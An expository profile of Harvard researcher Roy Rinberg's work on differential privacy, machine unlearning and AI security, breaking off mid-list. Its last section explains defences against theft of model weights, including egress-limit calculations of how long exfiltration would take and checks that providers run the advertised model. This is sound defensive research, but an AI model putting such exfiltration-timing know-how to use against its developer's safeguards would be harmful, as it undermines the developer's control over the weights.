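# Roy Rinberg: research on privacy, machine unlearning and AI security at Harvard

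## Education, early jobs and research on differential privacy

Roy Rinberg is a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard University. He studies the security of AI systems, the privacy of people whose data is used in machine learning, and machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. His advisers are Salil Vadhan, who studies the theory of computation and data privacy at Harvard, and Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who planned to split his time between the university and OpenAI from autumn 2025. Vadhan's *Curriculum Vitae* from February 2026 (Vadhan, 2026) lists Rinberg as a third-year student co-advised by Barak. The March 2025 version (Vadhan, 2025) and an undated page on Vadhan's website, *Roy Rinberg*, name Seth Neel as co-adviser, so the change happened between March 2025 and February 2026.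 In autumn 2025 Rinberg was head teaching assistant for Barak's course on AI safety, as he recounts in *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*.

### From lidar to privacy

Rinberg's own CV, from about April 2024, is the fullest record of his earlier career and the only source for most of his jobs before Harvard. He studied computer science and physics at New York University from 2014 to 2018 and spent his summers in research placements. At the Janelia Research Campus, a neuroscience centre, he cut the time needed to stitch together a pair of microscope images from 13.7 seconds to 1.8 seconds. In his last years at NYU, he worked with Bud Mishra on echo chambers in social networks. The work involved training separate language models on Reddit text and measuring the distance between them, and it led to a 2021 preprint, *Creolizing the Web*.

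From June 2018 to July 2021, Rinberg wrote software at Ouster, a San Francisco startup that makes lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light. He worked on collision avoidance and led the development of a system that predicted dangerous driving in real time on computers next to the sensors.

He left for a master's degree at Columbia University, which he began in August 2021 under Rachel Cummings and Steven Bellovin. A few weeks later, he wrote in *Cause Evaluation* (2021) that he wanted a "decently hard pivot" into internet privacy and security, and he set out to estimate how much good better cybersecurity policy could do. He chose security over privacy for the estimate because its effects are easier to count. The post also appeared in his newsletter, *Technically Private*, which had opened in August 2021 with an introduction to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to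 pursue what people intend. By late September he was recommending reading on differential privacy there. That year he also founded a group called Technically Private for graduate students at several universities who work on the legal, policy and technical sides of privacy and security.

Rinberg held several other posts during his years at Columbia. From January to June 2022 he was lead software engineer at Shelton AI, a company that applies machine learning to pension funds' investments in private equity. From May to September 2022 he worked with Nicolas Papernot at the Vector Institute in Toronto, where he contributed to two papers on individual privacy budgets. He then spent the academic year at the Knight First Amendment Institute, helping Arvind Narayanan explain how ranking algorithms affect speech online. He finished the master's in 2023 and started at Harvard that August, with Neel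 and Vadhan as advisers. The same year, according to OpenDP's *Roy Rinberg*, he was a graduate student intern at OpenDP, a project co-directed by Vadhan that builds open-source tools for differential privacy.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that the output of a computation changes little when one person's data enters or leaves the dataset. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. Take a randomized computation M and two datasets D and D′ that differ in a single person's record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

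Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget, ε (epsilon), limits how much one person's data may change the output, and a smaller ε sets a stricter limit. The number δ is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit, and it is zero in the strictest form of the definition.

An old survey technique illustrates the privacy budget, ε. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever used an illegal drug, and each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. A "yes" is three times as likely from a user as from a non-user, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1, with δ = 0. An observer who began at even odds about one respondent can be at most 75% sure after hearing the answer. The researcher can still learn about the group. If 40% of a large sample say yes, the true share of users p satisfies 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.40, which gives p = 30%.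 With a budget of 0.1, the observer could be at most about 52.5% sure about one respondent. With a budget of 8, the limit would be above 99.9%, so the worst-case guarantee would offer almost no protection.

Two properties make the definition usable for machine learning, where an algorithm consults the same data thousands of times. First, the total privacy loss is at most the sum of the epsilons of the successive computations, and finer accounting gives a smaller bound. Second, further processing of a private output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

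### Two ways to train a private model

The standard method for training a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent, which Martín Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which the model's numbers should move to reduce the error on that example) and takes a step along the average. One unusual example can have a very large gradient and leave a visible trace in the model. DP-SGD limits that trace in two operations at every step:

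1. The algorithm clips each example's gradient to a maximum length C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). Gradients already shorter than C stay as they are.
2. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, with a standard deviation of σ times C, before taking the step.

Clipping limits how much any one person can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. The algorithm also draws each batch at random, which adds protection because a person's data is exposed only in the steps that use their record. Software called an accountant calculates the total epsilon from the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps. Clipping distorts the gradients and the noise blurs them, so the model becomes less accurate.

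PATE, or Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles, adds noise to the votes of several models. Papernot and colleagues devised it some years before Rinberg came to Toronto. The data owner splits the sensitive dataset into separate parts and trains one "teacher" model on each. The teachers then vote on labels for a set of public, unlabelled examples. For each example, the owner counts the votes for every label, adds noise to the counts and keeps the label with the highest noisy count. The owner then trains a "student" model on the public examples with these labels and releases only the student to users.

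Only one teacher trains on each person's data, so that data can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 teachers label a handwritten digit, 200 choose 7 and 50 choose 1, and the noise added to each count has a standard deviation of 40. The noise will reverse the result about 0.4% of the time, compared with about 43% if the split were 130 to 120. PATE therefore works well when the teachers agree, which is also when a single vote matters least.

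### Letting people set their own budgets

In their standard form, both methods give everyone the same epsilon. If one hospital patient insists on an epsilon of 1 and the rest would accept 3, the hospital has to train at 1 or leave that patient out. Two 2023 papers led by Franziska Boenisch addressed this problem. Rinberg was the third of five authors on one and the fourth of five on the other, according to dblp's list of his publications, *Roy Rinberg*.

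*Individualized PATE* (Boenisch, Christopher Mühl, Rinberg and colleagues, 2023) adjusts how much each person's data can influence the vote. One method, upsampling, copies the records of people with larger privacy budgets into the training sets of several teachers. Someone whose record is with three teachers can change three votes, and so gives up more privacy than someone whose record is with one. The other method, weighting, groups people by budget, trains each teacher on a single group and gives more weight to the votes of teachers trained on higher-budget groups. In both methods the noise is the same for everyone, but the size of the contribution it must hide varies.

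They tested the methods on MNIST (images of handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the Adult dataset (census records, from which a model predicts income). The individualized versions produced more accurate students than PATE with one budget for all. One would expect some gain, because the baseline doesn't use the extra privacy that many people had agreed to give up. But upsampling and weighting could also have made the teachers worse or the vote less stable, so experiments were needed to show that a model can turn the extra budget into accuracy.

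*Have it your way* (2023), by Boenisch, Mühl, Adam Dziedzic, Rinberg and Papernot, carried the idea over to DP-SGD, which has two natural dials:

| Variant | What differs between groups | What stays the same | Effect of a larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | The chance that a record enters a batch | Clipping length and noise | The record takes part in more training steps |
| Scale | The clipping length | Sampling rate and absolute noise | The record can move the model further in each step |

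Suppose half the people in a dataset have a privacy budget of 1, half have a budget of 2, and ordinary training would draw 3% of the records for each batch. Sample might draw 2% of the first group's records and 4% of the second's, which keeps the average batch the same size. The ratio of these rates only approximates the ratio of the budgets, and the privacy accountant has to compute the exact rates. Scale instead clips the first group's gradients at length 1 and the second's at length 2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, it is twice as large as the biggest contribution anyone in the first group can make, and equal to the biggest in the second. A gradient of length 0.5 is below both limits, so under Scale, unlike Sample, the second group's extra budget has no effect on examples the model already handles well.

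Both variants classified images from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) more accurately than ordinary DP-SGD held to the strictest budget. As with PATE, this baseline protects the least demanding people more than they asked for. A single budget set at the average would give the strict group less protection than it was promised, which individual budgets avoid.

When individuals choose their own privacy budgets, the choice may itself be revealing, because people with something to hide have more reason to ask for strict protection. Whoever runs the training would therefore need to keep the budgets secret. Also, if patients with a rare disease mostly choose strict budgets, their records will count for less, and the model will probably serve them worse.

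### Fine-tuning and what epsilon leaves out

Private learning has changed since those experiments. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, a 2026 ICLR paper by Rehn, Zhao and colleagues, describes fine-tuning as the leading approach for large models under privacy constraints, in which a developer takes a model already trained on other data and trains it further on the private data with DP-SGD. The usual theory of clipping recommends a smaller clipping length when privacy is stricter, but in their fine-tuning experiments a larger one did better. Anyone who wanted to use Scale on a pretrained model would have to account for this, because Scale depends on choosing clipping lengths well.

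In *When is Differentially Private Finetuning Private?*, a position paper for a 2024 NeurIPS workshop, Rinberg and Pawelczyk argue that a differential privacy guarantee on the fine-tuning step "isn't enough" when the original training data resembles the private data. They start from a limit that the inventors of differential privacy had always accepted, which is that it protects what only your record could reveal, but not what someone could infer from general knowledge about people like you. For example, if a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premiums. The study would have reached the same finding without that smoker, so on the standard view it has not leaked the smoker's private information.

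In their view, that line was easier to maintain when people could guess what others knew. Someone hiding a pregnancy from colleagues has some idea of what those colleagues might notice, but nobody has a comparable idea of what a language model trained on most of the internet can infer from a shopping list.

As evidence, Rinberg and Pawelczyk cite an earlier test in which Boxin Wang and colleagues tried to extract email addresses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The addresses came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from the bankrupt company. With no example addresses in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the correct address in roughly 6% to 21% of cases, depending on how the question was worded, and GPT-3.5 did so in less than 8%. With five examples, GPT-4 reached 42% to 48%. The more capable model thus revealed personal information with less help from the prompt. Rinberg and Pawelczyk conclude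 that developers should report, alongside epsilon, how similar the private data is to the original training data and how capable the model is. Model size can serve as a rough measure of capability.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The Enron test involved no differentially private fine-tuning, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may differ in their training data as well as in size. Rinberg and Pawelczyk call the paper a work in progress and propose an experiment that would settle the question. It would take models of several sizes trained on the same data, fine-tune them with differential privacy on datasets that overlap with that data to varying degrees, and measure how much an attacker can reconstruct at each epsilon. They did not report running it. A defender of the standard view could also reply that the guarantee still bounds what the fine-tuning step adds. Rinberg and Pawelczyk accept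 that the definition does not cover background knowledge, but object that people will take "private" to mean more than the definition promises. That objection seems fair, but their claim that differential privacy is "the wrong notion" for such a world goes well beyond it.

Later work supports the narrower point that epsilon alone is a poor guide to what a model will reveal. In *Empirical Privacy Variance* (ICML 2025), Hu, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned language models to the same (ε, δ) guarantee with different training settings and found that the models varied significantly in how much they memorized. This variation came from settings such as those that govern DP-SGD, not from overlap with the original training data, so the experiment Rinberg and Pawelczyk proposed would still be worth doing.

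### Does the shape of the noise matter?

Rinberg's most recent privacy paper returns to the mechanism itself. It grew out of his time at Columbia, where his CV lists a project with Cummings and Bellovin on extensions of the usual noise distributions. Rinberg, Ilia Shumailov, Vikrant Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian*, asked whether the field's two habitual choices of noise are the best ones. They studied the generalized Gaussian family, in which the probability of drawing a noise value x is proportional to

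exp(−(|x|/σ)^β), with β at least 1.

σ sets the spread of the noise and β sets its shape. The formula gives Laplace noise, which has a sharp peak and long tails, at β = 1 and Gaussian noise at β = 2. As β grows further, the curve flattens in the middle and drops more steeply at the edges. Laplace noise lands more than four standard deviations from zero about once in 290 draws, compared with about once in 16,000 for Gaussian noise. It was reasonable to suspect that some value of β between or beyond these two would disturb a model less for the same privacy.

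A fair test has to hold privacy constant while β varies, and nobody had the tools to do that for most values of β. Rinberg and his co-authors proved that every member of the family satisfies differential privacy, and they extended an existing numerical accountant to compute the total privacy loss for any β. They also showed that the amount of computation this takes does not depend on the number of dimensions of the noise. This matters for DP-SGD, which adds a separate noise value to each of a model's parameters, often millions of them.

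They then used the noise in both PATE and DP-SGD and compared test accuracy. Accuracy depended only weakly on the shape parameter β, and Gaussian noise was generally close to the best choice. They present this as a negative result, but it gives practitioners, most of whom already use Gaussian noise for convenience, a reason not to look for alternatives in this family. A likely explanation, at least for DP-SGD, is that training adds up noise over thousands of steps, and sums of many independent random values tend towards a Gaussian whatever the shape of each one. The search covered only independent draws from a one-parameter family, so other designs, such as noise that partly cancels out from one training step to the next, might still do better.

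## Removing the influence of training data from a model

Differential privacy has to be part of training from the start, whereas machine unlearning is applied to a model that has already been trained. A developer may discover that some of the training data was poisoned, outdated or copyrighted, or a person may ask a company to delete their data under the European Union's right to be forgotten. The examples whose influence the developer wants to remove are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data is called the retain set.

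One solution always works: discard the model and train a new one on the retain set alone. For a large model this costs too much to repeat for every request, so unlearning methods look for a shortcut from the existing model to the one that retraining would have produced. Seth Neel, later one of Rinberg's advisers, and two co-authors stated this goal formally in 2021. Let A be the training algorithm, S the full dataset, F the forget set and U the unlearning method. For every set O of possible models,

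Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S∖F) ∈ O] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two probabilities exchanged. The form comes from differential privacy. The definition compares probabilities because training is random, and two runs on the same data give different models. For simple models there are fast methods that provably meet it. For large neural networks, methods with proofs tend to cost accuracy or require changes to the original training, so most researchers rely on heuristics and test them by experiment.

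### Why raising the error misses the target

The usual heuristic is gradient ascent, which updates the model to raise its error on the forget set, often alongside ordinary training on the retain set to preserve performance on other data. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024) argue in *Attribute-to-Delete* that this approach lacks a target, because the error on a forgotten example should rise only to a retrained model's error, which nobody knows without retraining.

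For some forgotten examples, the error should hardly rise. In a plain-language account, Georgiev, Park and colleagues imagine a language model that has to forget the Harry Potter books. A model that had never read them could still complete a passage about a man making telephone calls and shouting, because it would have learned from other novels. If the model fails on that passage after unlearning, it has become less like a model that never read the books. The error may also need to rise on retained examples that resemble forgotten ones, if the model had learned them partly from those.

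Examples also reach their targets at different times. When the team ran SCRUB, then the leading method of this kind, the model's behaviour on many forgotten images came close to the retrained model's and then overshot it as the algorithm continued. This meant that no single stopping point suited all the images.

The paper appeared at ICLR 2025 as *Machine Unlearning via Simulated Oracle Matching*. Its first four authors, Kristian Georgiev, Rinberg, Sung Min Park and Shivam Garg, are listed as equal contributors, with no further breakdown of their roles in the paper. Georgiev and Aleksander Madry were at MIT, Neel was at Harvard Business School, and Rinberg listed both the business school and Harvard's engineering school. Park and Andrew Ilyas were at Stanford but had done most of their work on the paper at MIT. Garg was at Microsoft Research but had done most of his at Harvard Business School.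 The paper is Rinberg's only joint work with Ilyas or Madry in his dblp list as of January 2026.

### Predicting what a retrained model would do

Their method gets the missing targets from data attribution, which predicts how a model's outputs would change if its training set were different. The tool they use is a datamodel, a formula that takes a list of training examples and returns the output that a model trained on them would probably give on one particular input x. A linear datamodel adds up one weight per training example:

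f̂ₓ(S′) = β₀(x) + Σ_{i ∈ S′} βᵢ(x).

Here S′ is the set the model is trained on, and βᵢ(x) is how much including example i raises or lowers the output on x. The team found these weights by training thousands of models on random halves of the data, recording each model's outputs and fitting a regression that sets most of the weights to zero.

Suppose the training set has four images. A and B are dogs facing left, C is a dog facing right and D is a cat. The output of interest is the margin, the amount by which the model's score for the right label exceeds its score for the wrong one. The weights might be:

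| Training image | Effect on the margin for A | Effect on the margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.4 |

Say the trained model's actual margins are 3.7 on A and 3.2 on B. To estimate the margins after retraining without A, the method subtracts A's weight from each, which gives 1.7 for A and 2.4 for B. The retrained model would still recognize A as a dog, with less confidence, and it would be slightly less sure of B as well. Gradient ascent on A would have no reason to stop at 1.7. In general the estimate is

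h(x) = fₓ(θ) − Σ_{i ∈ F} βᵢ(x),

where fₓ(θ) is the existing model's output on x.

If the developer wants to forget both dogs, the target must also account for their effects on each other. For A, it is 3.7 − 2.0 − 1.0 = 0.7. A cruder method that counted only each image's effect on itself would give 1.7. Georgiev and his co-authors tested the cruder method and found that it did as well as the full method on random forget sets, whose images are mostly unrelated, but clearly worse on groups of related images.

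These estimates change only the outputs, so the original weights still carry the influence of the forgotten data. Every new input would also need its own datamodel. The last step, datamodel matching, therefore fine-tunes the existing model. It takes the whole forget set and a sample of the retain set, computes the target h(x) for each example, and adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and those targets. Once the model's output for an example matches the target, that example no longer contributes to the updates, so running the algorithm too long does much less harm.

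The team first tested whether the matching step could work at all by giving it perfect targets, taken from models they had retrained. They also analysed a simple linear model with 400 features and 100 training examples, five of which were to be forgotten. Matching worked there only when it included those five, because less than 0.01% of the necessary change lay in directions that the retained examples could influence. The team proved that when training uses small random batches, the squared distance to the retrained model shrinks exponentially under matching, whereas under ordinary training on the retained examples it can shrink no faster than 1/t² after t steps. With full batches and a strong penalty on large weights, however, ordinary training was slightly faster.

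### Measuring the distance to retraining

The standard test for unlearning had been an attack called U-LiRA, in which an adversary looks at a model's output and guesses whether the model unlearned an example or never saw it. An unlearning method passes if the adversary is right 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. A model that gives the same output for everything also passes, because its output gives the adversary no information. On CIFAR-10, the team got a nearly perfect U-LiRA score with gradient ascent by letting it damage the model until validation accuracy had dropped by 20%.

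They proposed a direct comparison instead, KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins. For each forget set they trained 100 models without it and produced 100 unlearned models. For each image they sorted the two groups' margins into 20 bins and computed

KL = Σ_b p_b · ln(p_b / q_b),

where p_b is the share of retrained models in bin b and q_b the share of unlearned ones. If the retrained models split 80–20 between two bins and the unlearned ones split 50–50, the score is about 0.19. A perfect match scores 0. Where a bin is empty the team substituted a tiny probability, which caps the score at about 12. They reported the 95th percentile for forgotten, retained and validation images separately, so a method could not hide a minority of badly handled images behind a good average.

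*Mirror Mirror on the Wall, Have I Forgotten it All?* (2025) reports that unlearned models stay much closer to the original model than independently trained ones do, so someone who has the original can tell them apart. KLoM does not measure this closeness, because it compares two populations of outputs and does not compare an unlearned model with the model it came from. Datamodel matching makes a small change to an existing model, so its results could score well on KLoM and still be distinguishable from independently trained models in this way.

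### What datamodel matching achieved, and at what cost

The experiments covered CIFAR-10 and Living-17, a set of animal photographs from the larger ImageNet collection. CIFAR-10 had nine forget sets. Three were random, with 10, 100 and either 500 or 1,000 images (the paper gives both figures for the last). The other six were groups of 10 to 500 related images, such as dogs facing the same way. Living-17 had one random set of 500 images and two sets of 200 images from a single kind of animal. The comparison methods were gradient ascent, ordinary training on the retain set, SCRUB, partial retraining and doing nothing.

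With perfect targets, matching came close to the retrained models using less than 5% of the compute needed for full retraining. Partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Replacing the perfect targets with datamodel estimates gave nearly the same quality, while the earlier gradient methods often scored worse overall than leaving the model unchanged. On one CIFAR-10 forget set, gradient ascent reduced accuracy to 10.9%, about what random guessing gives with ten labels, and SCRUB's accuracy fell below 82% on two others. Datamodel matching stayed between 89.4% and 90% throughout, close to the retrained models' accuracy of about 88.4%.

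The team tuned each rival method separately for every forget set and reported its best score. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), which uses the same measure and forget sets and obtains consistent results, objects to choosing the best run after seeing the evaluation. The objection is sound, but here the practice favoured the rivals, which makes the lead of datamodel matching more convincing. The team also used datamodels to pick the six related groups on CIFAR-10, which is more worrying. Datamodels capture the structure of those groups well, and this may have helped a method built on datamodels. However, the method also led on Living-17, where the groups came from existing ImageNet categories.

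The method also fine-tunes on the forget set, so a good score there shows that the model matched the targets it was given. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught models invented facts and compared unlearned models with retrained ones. Methods that matched the retrained model on the questions used for unlearning still kept knowledge of related facts held out from the process. On those facts, they missed the level of a model that had never learned them by 2.82 nats, roughly a factor of 17 in probability. Georgiev and colleagues also measured KLoM on validation images, but these came from the whole dataset and not specifically from the neighbourhood of the forget set.

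The 5% figure excludes the compute needed to build the datamodels, which the team treats as a one-time step shared by all later requests. For the main results, they trained 20,000 models, each on half the data, which is equivalent to about 10,000 full training runs. They found that 1,000 models were enough for effective unlearning, but that is still about 500 full runs. Since each request saves 95% of the compute of retraining, a developer would need more than 500 requests before the method used less compute overall than retraining each time. The team tested only single requests, and they expect that the datamodels might need recalibrating after many. A faster attribution method called TRAK reduced the compute a thousandfold, and although its unlearning was less accurate, it still beat the earlier methods. TRAK is therefore the more plausible route to practical use, at least for classifiers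 with few labels. Extending the method to language models, which choose among thousands of possible next tokens, would need further shortcuts.

Datamodel matching also has no proven guarantee for neural networks. In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues obtain a formal guarantee by adding noise while fine-tuning on the retain set. For a legal deletion request, a guarantee may matter more than a good score, since the score covers only the forget sets that were tested.

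Other groups have also used KLoM. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies it to CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 labels, but with only 10 models per comparison, which makes the estimates much rougher. KLoM takes a lot of compute because every new forget set needs its own retrained models. *Data-Unlearn-Bench*, a public benchmark by Rinberg, Puigdemont, Martin Pawelczyk and Volkan Cevher, addresses this by supplying the trained models and the retrained models' outputs in advance.

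### How far does forgetting spread?

Developers often want to remove a whole subject from a language model rather than a list of training examples. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) asked what other knowledge the model loses, such as whether a model that unlearns virology also gets worse at questions about allergies. The usual evaluation compares accuracy on the unwanted subject with accuracy on a general exam, so it misses effects on related subjects.

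They define the ripple effect as a curve. Let U(θ, c) be the accuracy of model θ on questions about concept c, and let θ′ be the model after unlearning. At distance x from the target, the ripple effect is the average of

U(θ, c′) − U(θ′, c′)

over all concepts c′ at that distance. A benchmark for this needs questions at every distance, and the team built a pipeline that generates them automatically:

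1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reads each question in an existing test of the unwanted subject and names its topic.
2. A search system finds the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest to that topic, using numerical representations of their text.
3. Claude extracts facts from each article and writes five multiple-choice questions based on them.
4. The original and unlearned models answer the questions, and the difference in accuracy at each distance gives the curve.

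WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 questions used as a proxy for hazardous biological knowledge, was the starting point for generating 584 topics and 352,961 new questions. The nearest articles cover closely related biology, those ranked between about 250 and 500 cover general medical subjects such as herd immunity, and those beyond 500 are essentially unrelated.

The team tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, an open language model from Meta. All eight caused their largest losses near the target, and nearly all recovered with distance, but at different rates. Five of them illustrate the range:

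| Method | What it does to the model | Accuracy far from the target |
|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | Raises error on the forget data while keeping it low on the retain data | Large losses persist |
| TAR | Trains the model to resist later attempts to restore the knowledge | Large losses persist |
| ELM | Trains the model to respond like one that doesn't know the subject | Recovers smoothly |
| RR | Redirects internal activity on the subject towards unrelated patterns | Close to the original |
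| PB&J | Removes the subject's directions from the model's internal activity | Close to the original |

The other three were RMU, which disrupts the model's internal activity on the subject, a version of RMU hardened by adversarial training, and RepNoise, which makes that activity resemble random noise. In earlier reports, these same methods caused only minimal losses on MMLU, a general exam. Rinberg and his co-authors conclude that all eight methods do non-trivial damage far from the target. This is hard to reconcile with their own more detailed analysis, in which RR and PB&J stay close to the original model even late in unlearning.

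The result also depends on when unlearning stops. Under RMU, accuracy fell steadily as unlearning went on, while under ELM it dropped sharply and then partly recovered. The team found nearly identical curves on other models and concluded that the shape of the curve depends on the method, not the model. The evidence is mostly from ELM, which they ran on four model families. They ran RMU on two and the other six methods only on Llama.

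Their most striking result is that the unlearned models did badly on the original WMDP-Bio questions but much better on new questions about the closest topics. The team attributes this gap to the methods suppressing particular phrasings while leaving the underlying knowledge largely in place. That would fit with the held-out facts in Yang and Yeung's experiment, and with *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, in which Du, Wang and colleagues could still detect texts that language models had supposedly forgotten. But specialists wrote the WMDP-Bio questions about hazardous biology, while Claude wrote the new ones from an encyclopedia, so the WMDP-Bio questions may simply be harder. A fair comparison would subtract the original model's accuracy on each set. The gap also shrinks considerably when the team measures distance by textual similarity instead of rank.

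To check the questions, the team collected more than 5,200 responses from 61 online workers. When one topic was very close to the target and the other was distant, workers picked the closer one 85% to 97% of the time, but when both were distant they did no better than chance. They answered 71% to 76% of questions correctly with the extracted facts and 46% to 48% without them. So the broad distance bands match people's judgments, and the questions depend on the facts.

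However, B or C is the correct answer to 82% of the questions. The team notes this and considers it harmless for comparisons because both models are given the same questions, but that holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model picks most often when guessing. A badly damaged model would score 44% if it always chose C and 8% if it always chose D. This could account for some of the difference between methods, and shuffling the answers would remove the problem.

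RippleBench also measures every change from the original model, whereas datamodel matching aims to match a retrained one. A model that had never studied virology would probably know less about allergies too, so part of each curve may be the correct result of forgetting rather than damage. Without a retrained model for comparison, nobody can tell how large that part is. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) combines the two ideas for classifiers by comparing accuracy with a retrained model's on retained examples that resemble the forgotten ones. It counts forgetting too much as an error. Retraining a large language model would be very expensive, but training a small model with and without one subject could show how much of a ripple is legitimate.

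Rinberg has also worked on keeping data out of training in the first place, contributing to a tool by the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner that helps dataset publishers protect their data from scrapers.

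## Protecting model weights and auditing AI companies

In OpenDP's *Roy Rinberg*, written after he arrived at Harvard in 2023, Rinberg described his research as primarily about data privacy. By November 2025 he was also working on AI security as a fellow at MATS, a research programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors in AI alignment, governance and security. His work there led to three papers, two in November 2025 and one in April 2026.

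Keri Warr is a co-author of all three. She is the technical lead of Anthropic's infrastructure security engineering team, according to MATS's *Keri Warr*. Her group at MATS works on defences against the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

In 2025, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues published a method for detecting the theft of a model's weights from the servers that run it. They estimated that it would slow a thief more than 200-fold on one open model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter, Rinberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for customers to check that a provider ran the model it advertised, even though rounding makes honest runs differ slightly. The method fixes the random choices in advance and measures how far the provider's output departs from a trusted copy's. With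 300 tokens (words or pieces of words), it could detect almost perfectly when a provider had substituted a cheaper, lower-precision version.

### Why compressed text permits a tighter limit

The third paper is about egress limits, which cap how much data may leave a server in a given time. If the only cable out of a data centre carries at most 100 GB a day, an attacker who controls every machine inside still can't take more than that in a day. Anthropic already uses egress limits among its defences. But the limit has to leave room for the model's answers to customers. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that text compresses much better than weights do, so a company that compresses its answers before sending them can set a lower limit.

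Rinberg puts numbers on this in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026). If the limit is just high enough for normal traffic, the shortest time in which a thief could copy a model is

days = W / (r × V),

where W is the size of the weights, V is the volume of text the company sends each day, and r is the compression ratio, the compressed size divided by the original size. With 1 TB of weights and 1 TB of text a day, the thief needs one day. If the text compresses to a tenth of its size, the company can cut the limit to 0.1 TB a day, and one day becomes ten. Compressing the weights would win back some of that time. If they shrank to 70% of their size, for example, the ten days would become seven.

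The traffic figure is rough. Rinberg started from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handles about a trillion tokens a day. He calculated this as 500 GB at two bytes per token, but the correct figure is 2 TB. With his other assumptions unchanged, the correction raises his estimate for OpenAI from 1 TB to about 4 TB a day. A commenter on the post used figures from OpenAI, Google and xAI to estimate 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 TB for a model's weights. Rinberg replied that he largely agreed. With those ranges, sending out the weights without compression could take from about two and a half hours to ten days. Compression multiplies this time by the same factor across the range.

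Another reader objected that someone would surely notice if a thief took over all of a company's traffic for a day. Rinberg agreed, and noted that a thief who could use only a tenth of the channel would need ten times as long. A real limit would also need headroom for busy periods, which would help the thief. An egress limit appeals to him because it holds whatever the attacker does and is simple to check, since it takes fewer than 200 lines of code or is "literally just the width of a wire". He expects it to make a theft take days or weeks instead of finishing before anyone can react, which gives monitoring and response teams time to stop it.

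### Compression that loses nothing

Arithmetic coding is a compression method that spends few bits on likely text and many on unlikely text. It needs a probability for each possible next token, and language models produce exactly that. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. If the first token of the message had probability 1/2, the encoder keeps the half of the interval that belongs to that token. If the second had probability 1/4, it keeps a quarter of that half, which leaves an interval of width 1/8. Any number inside the final interval identifies the whole message, and writing one down takes about −log₂(1/8) = 3 bits. For a message of n tokens the cost is roughly

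Σᵢ −log₂ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) bits.

The receiver runs the same model, gets the same probabilities and works out which tokens the number stands for.

A model that predicts the text better therefore compresses it better. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues used this to improve on earlier work. They sorted a large collection of real chatbot conversations by topic and trained a separate adapter for the open model Mistral-7B on each of ten topics. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that specializes a model with little compute. The base model achieved a compression ratio of 0.18, and the adapter for the right topic lowered this to 0.09, or about 1.4 bits per token, compared with 15 for an uncompressed token. On a second collection, the ratio fell from 0.17 to 0.10.

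In practice the server has to guess the topic. A simple search system given only the user's prompt picked the right adapter 55% of the time, and the ratio was still 0.10. Wrong guesses did little harm. Even an adapter for the wrong topic averaged a ratio of 0.13, presumably because it had learned what chatbot conversations look like in general. A company would have to train adapters on its own model's answers, and its ratio might differ.

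The obstacle to using this today is rounding differences between machines, which *DiFR* also deals with. Sender and receiver must compute identical probabilities, and even a tiny difference can garble everything after it. The team suggests restarting the code at regular intervals so that an error spoils only one block, but still regards the problem as open.

### Shorter answers and ten questions

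Most chatbot users need a useful answer and don't mind how it is worded. The simplest way to exploit this is to have the model rewrite its answer as briefly as it can, then compress the result. On competition mathematics problems, answers by Claude Opus, the largest of the three Claude models in the study, had a compression ratio of 0.073 as first written, 0.039 after rewriting, and 0.034 when the most compressible of ten rewrites was chosen. The rewrites were about four times shorter, but the ratio fell only by about half because they had lost the predictable phrases that compress best. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points. The team did not test whether the answers were still clear or complete, which matters to someone who wants to learn from them.

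The most ambitious method resembles the game Twenty Questions. It uses Claude Haiku, a small model that runs outside the egress limit, and Opus, which runs behind it:

1. Haiku drafts an answer to the user's problem.
2. It writes ten yes/no questions about its own draft, such as whether a particular step is correct.
3. Opus answers each question with a single bit.
4. Haiku revises its draft using the ten answers.

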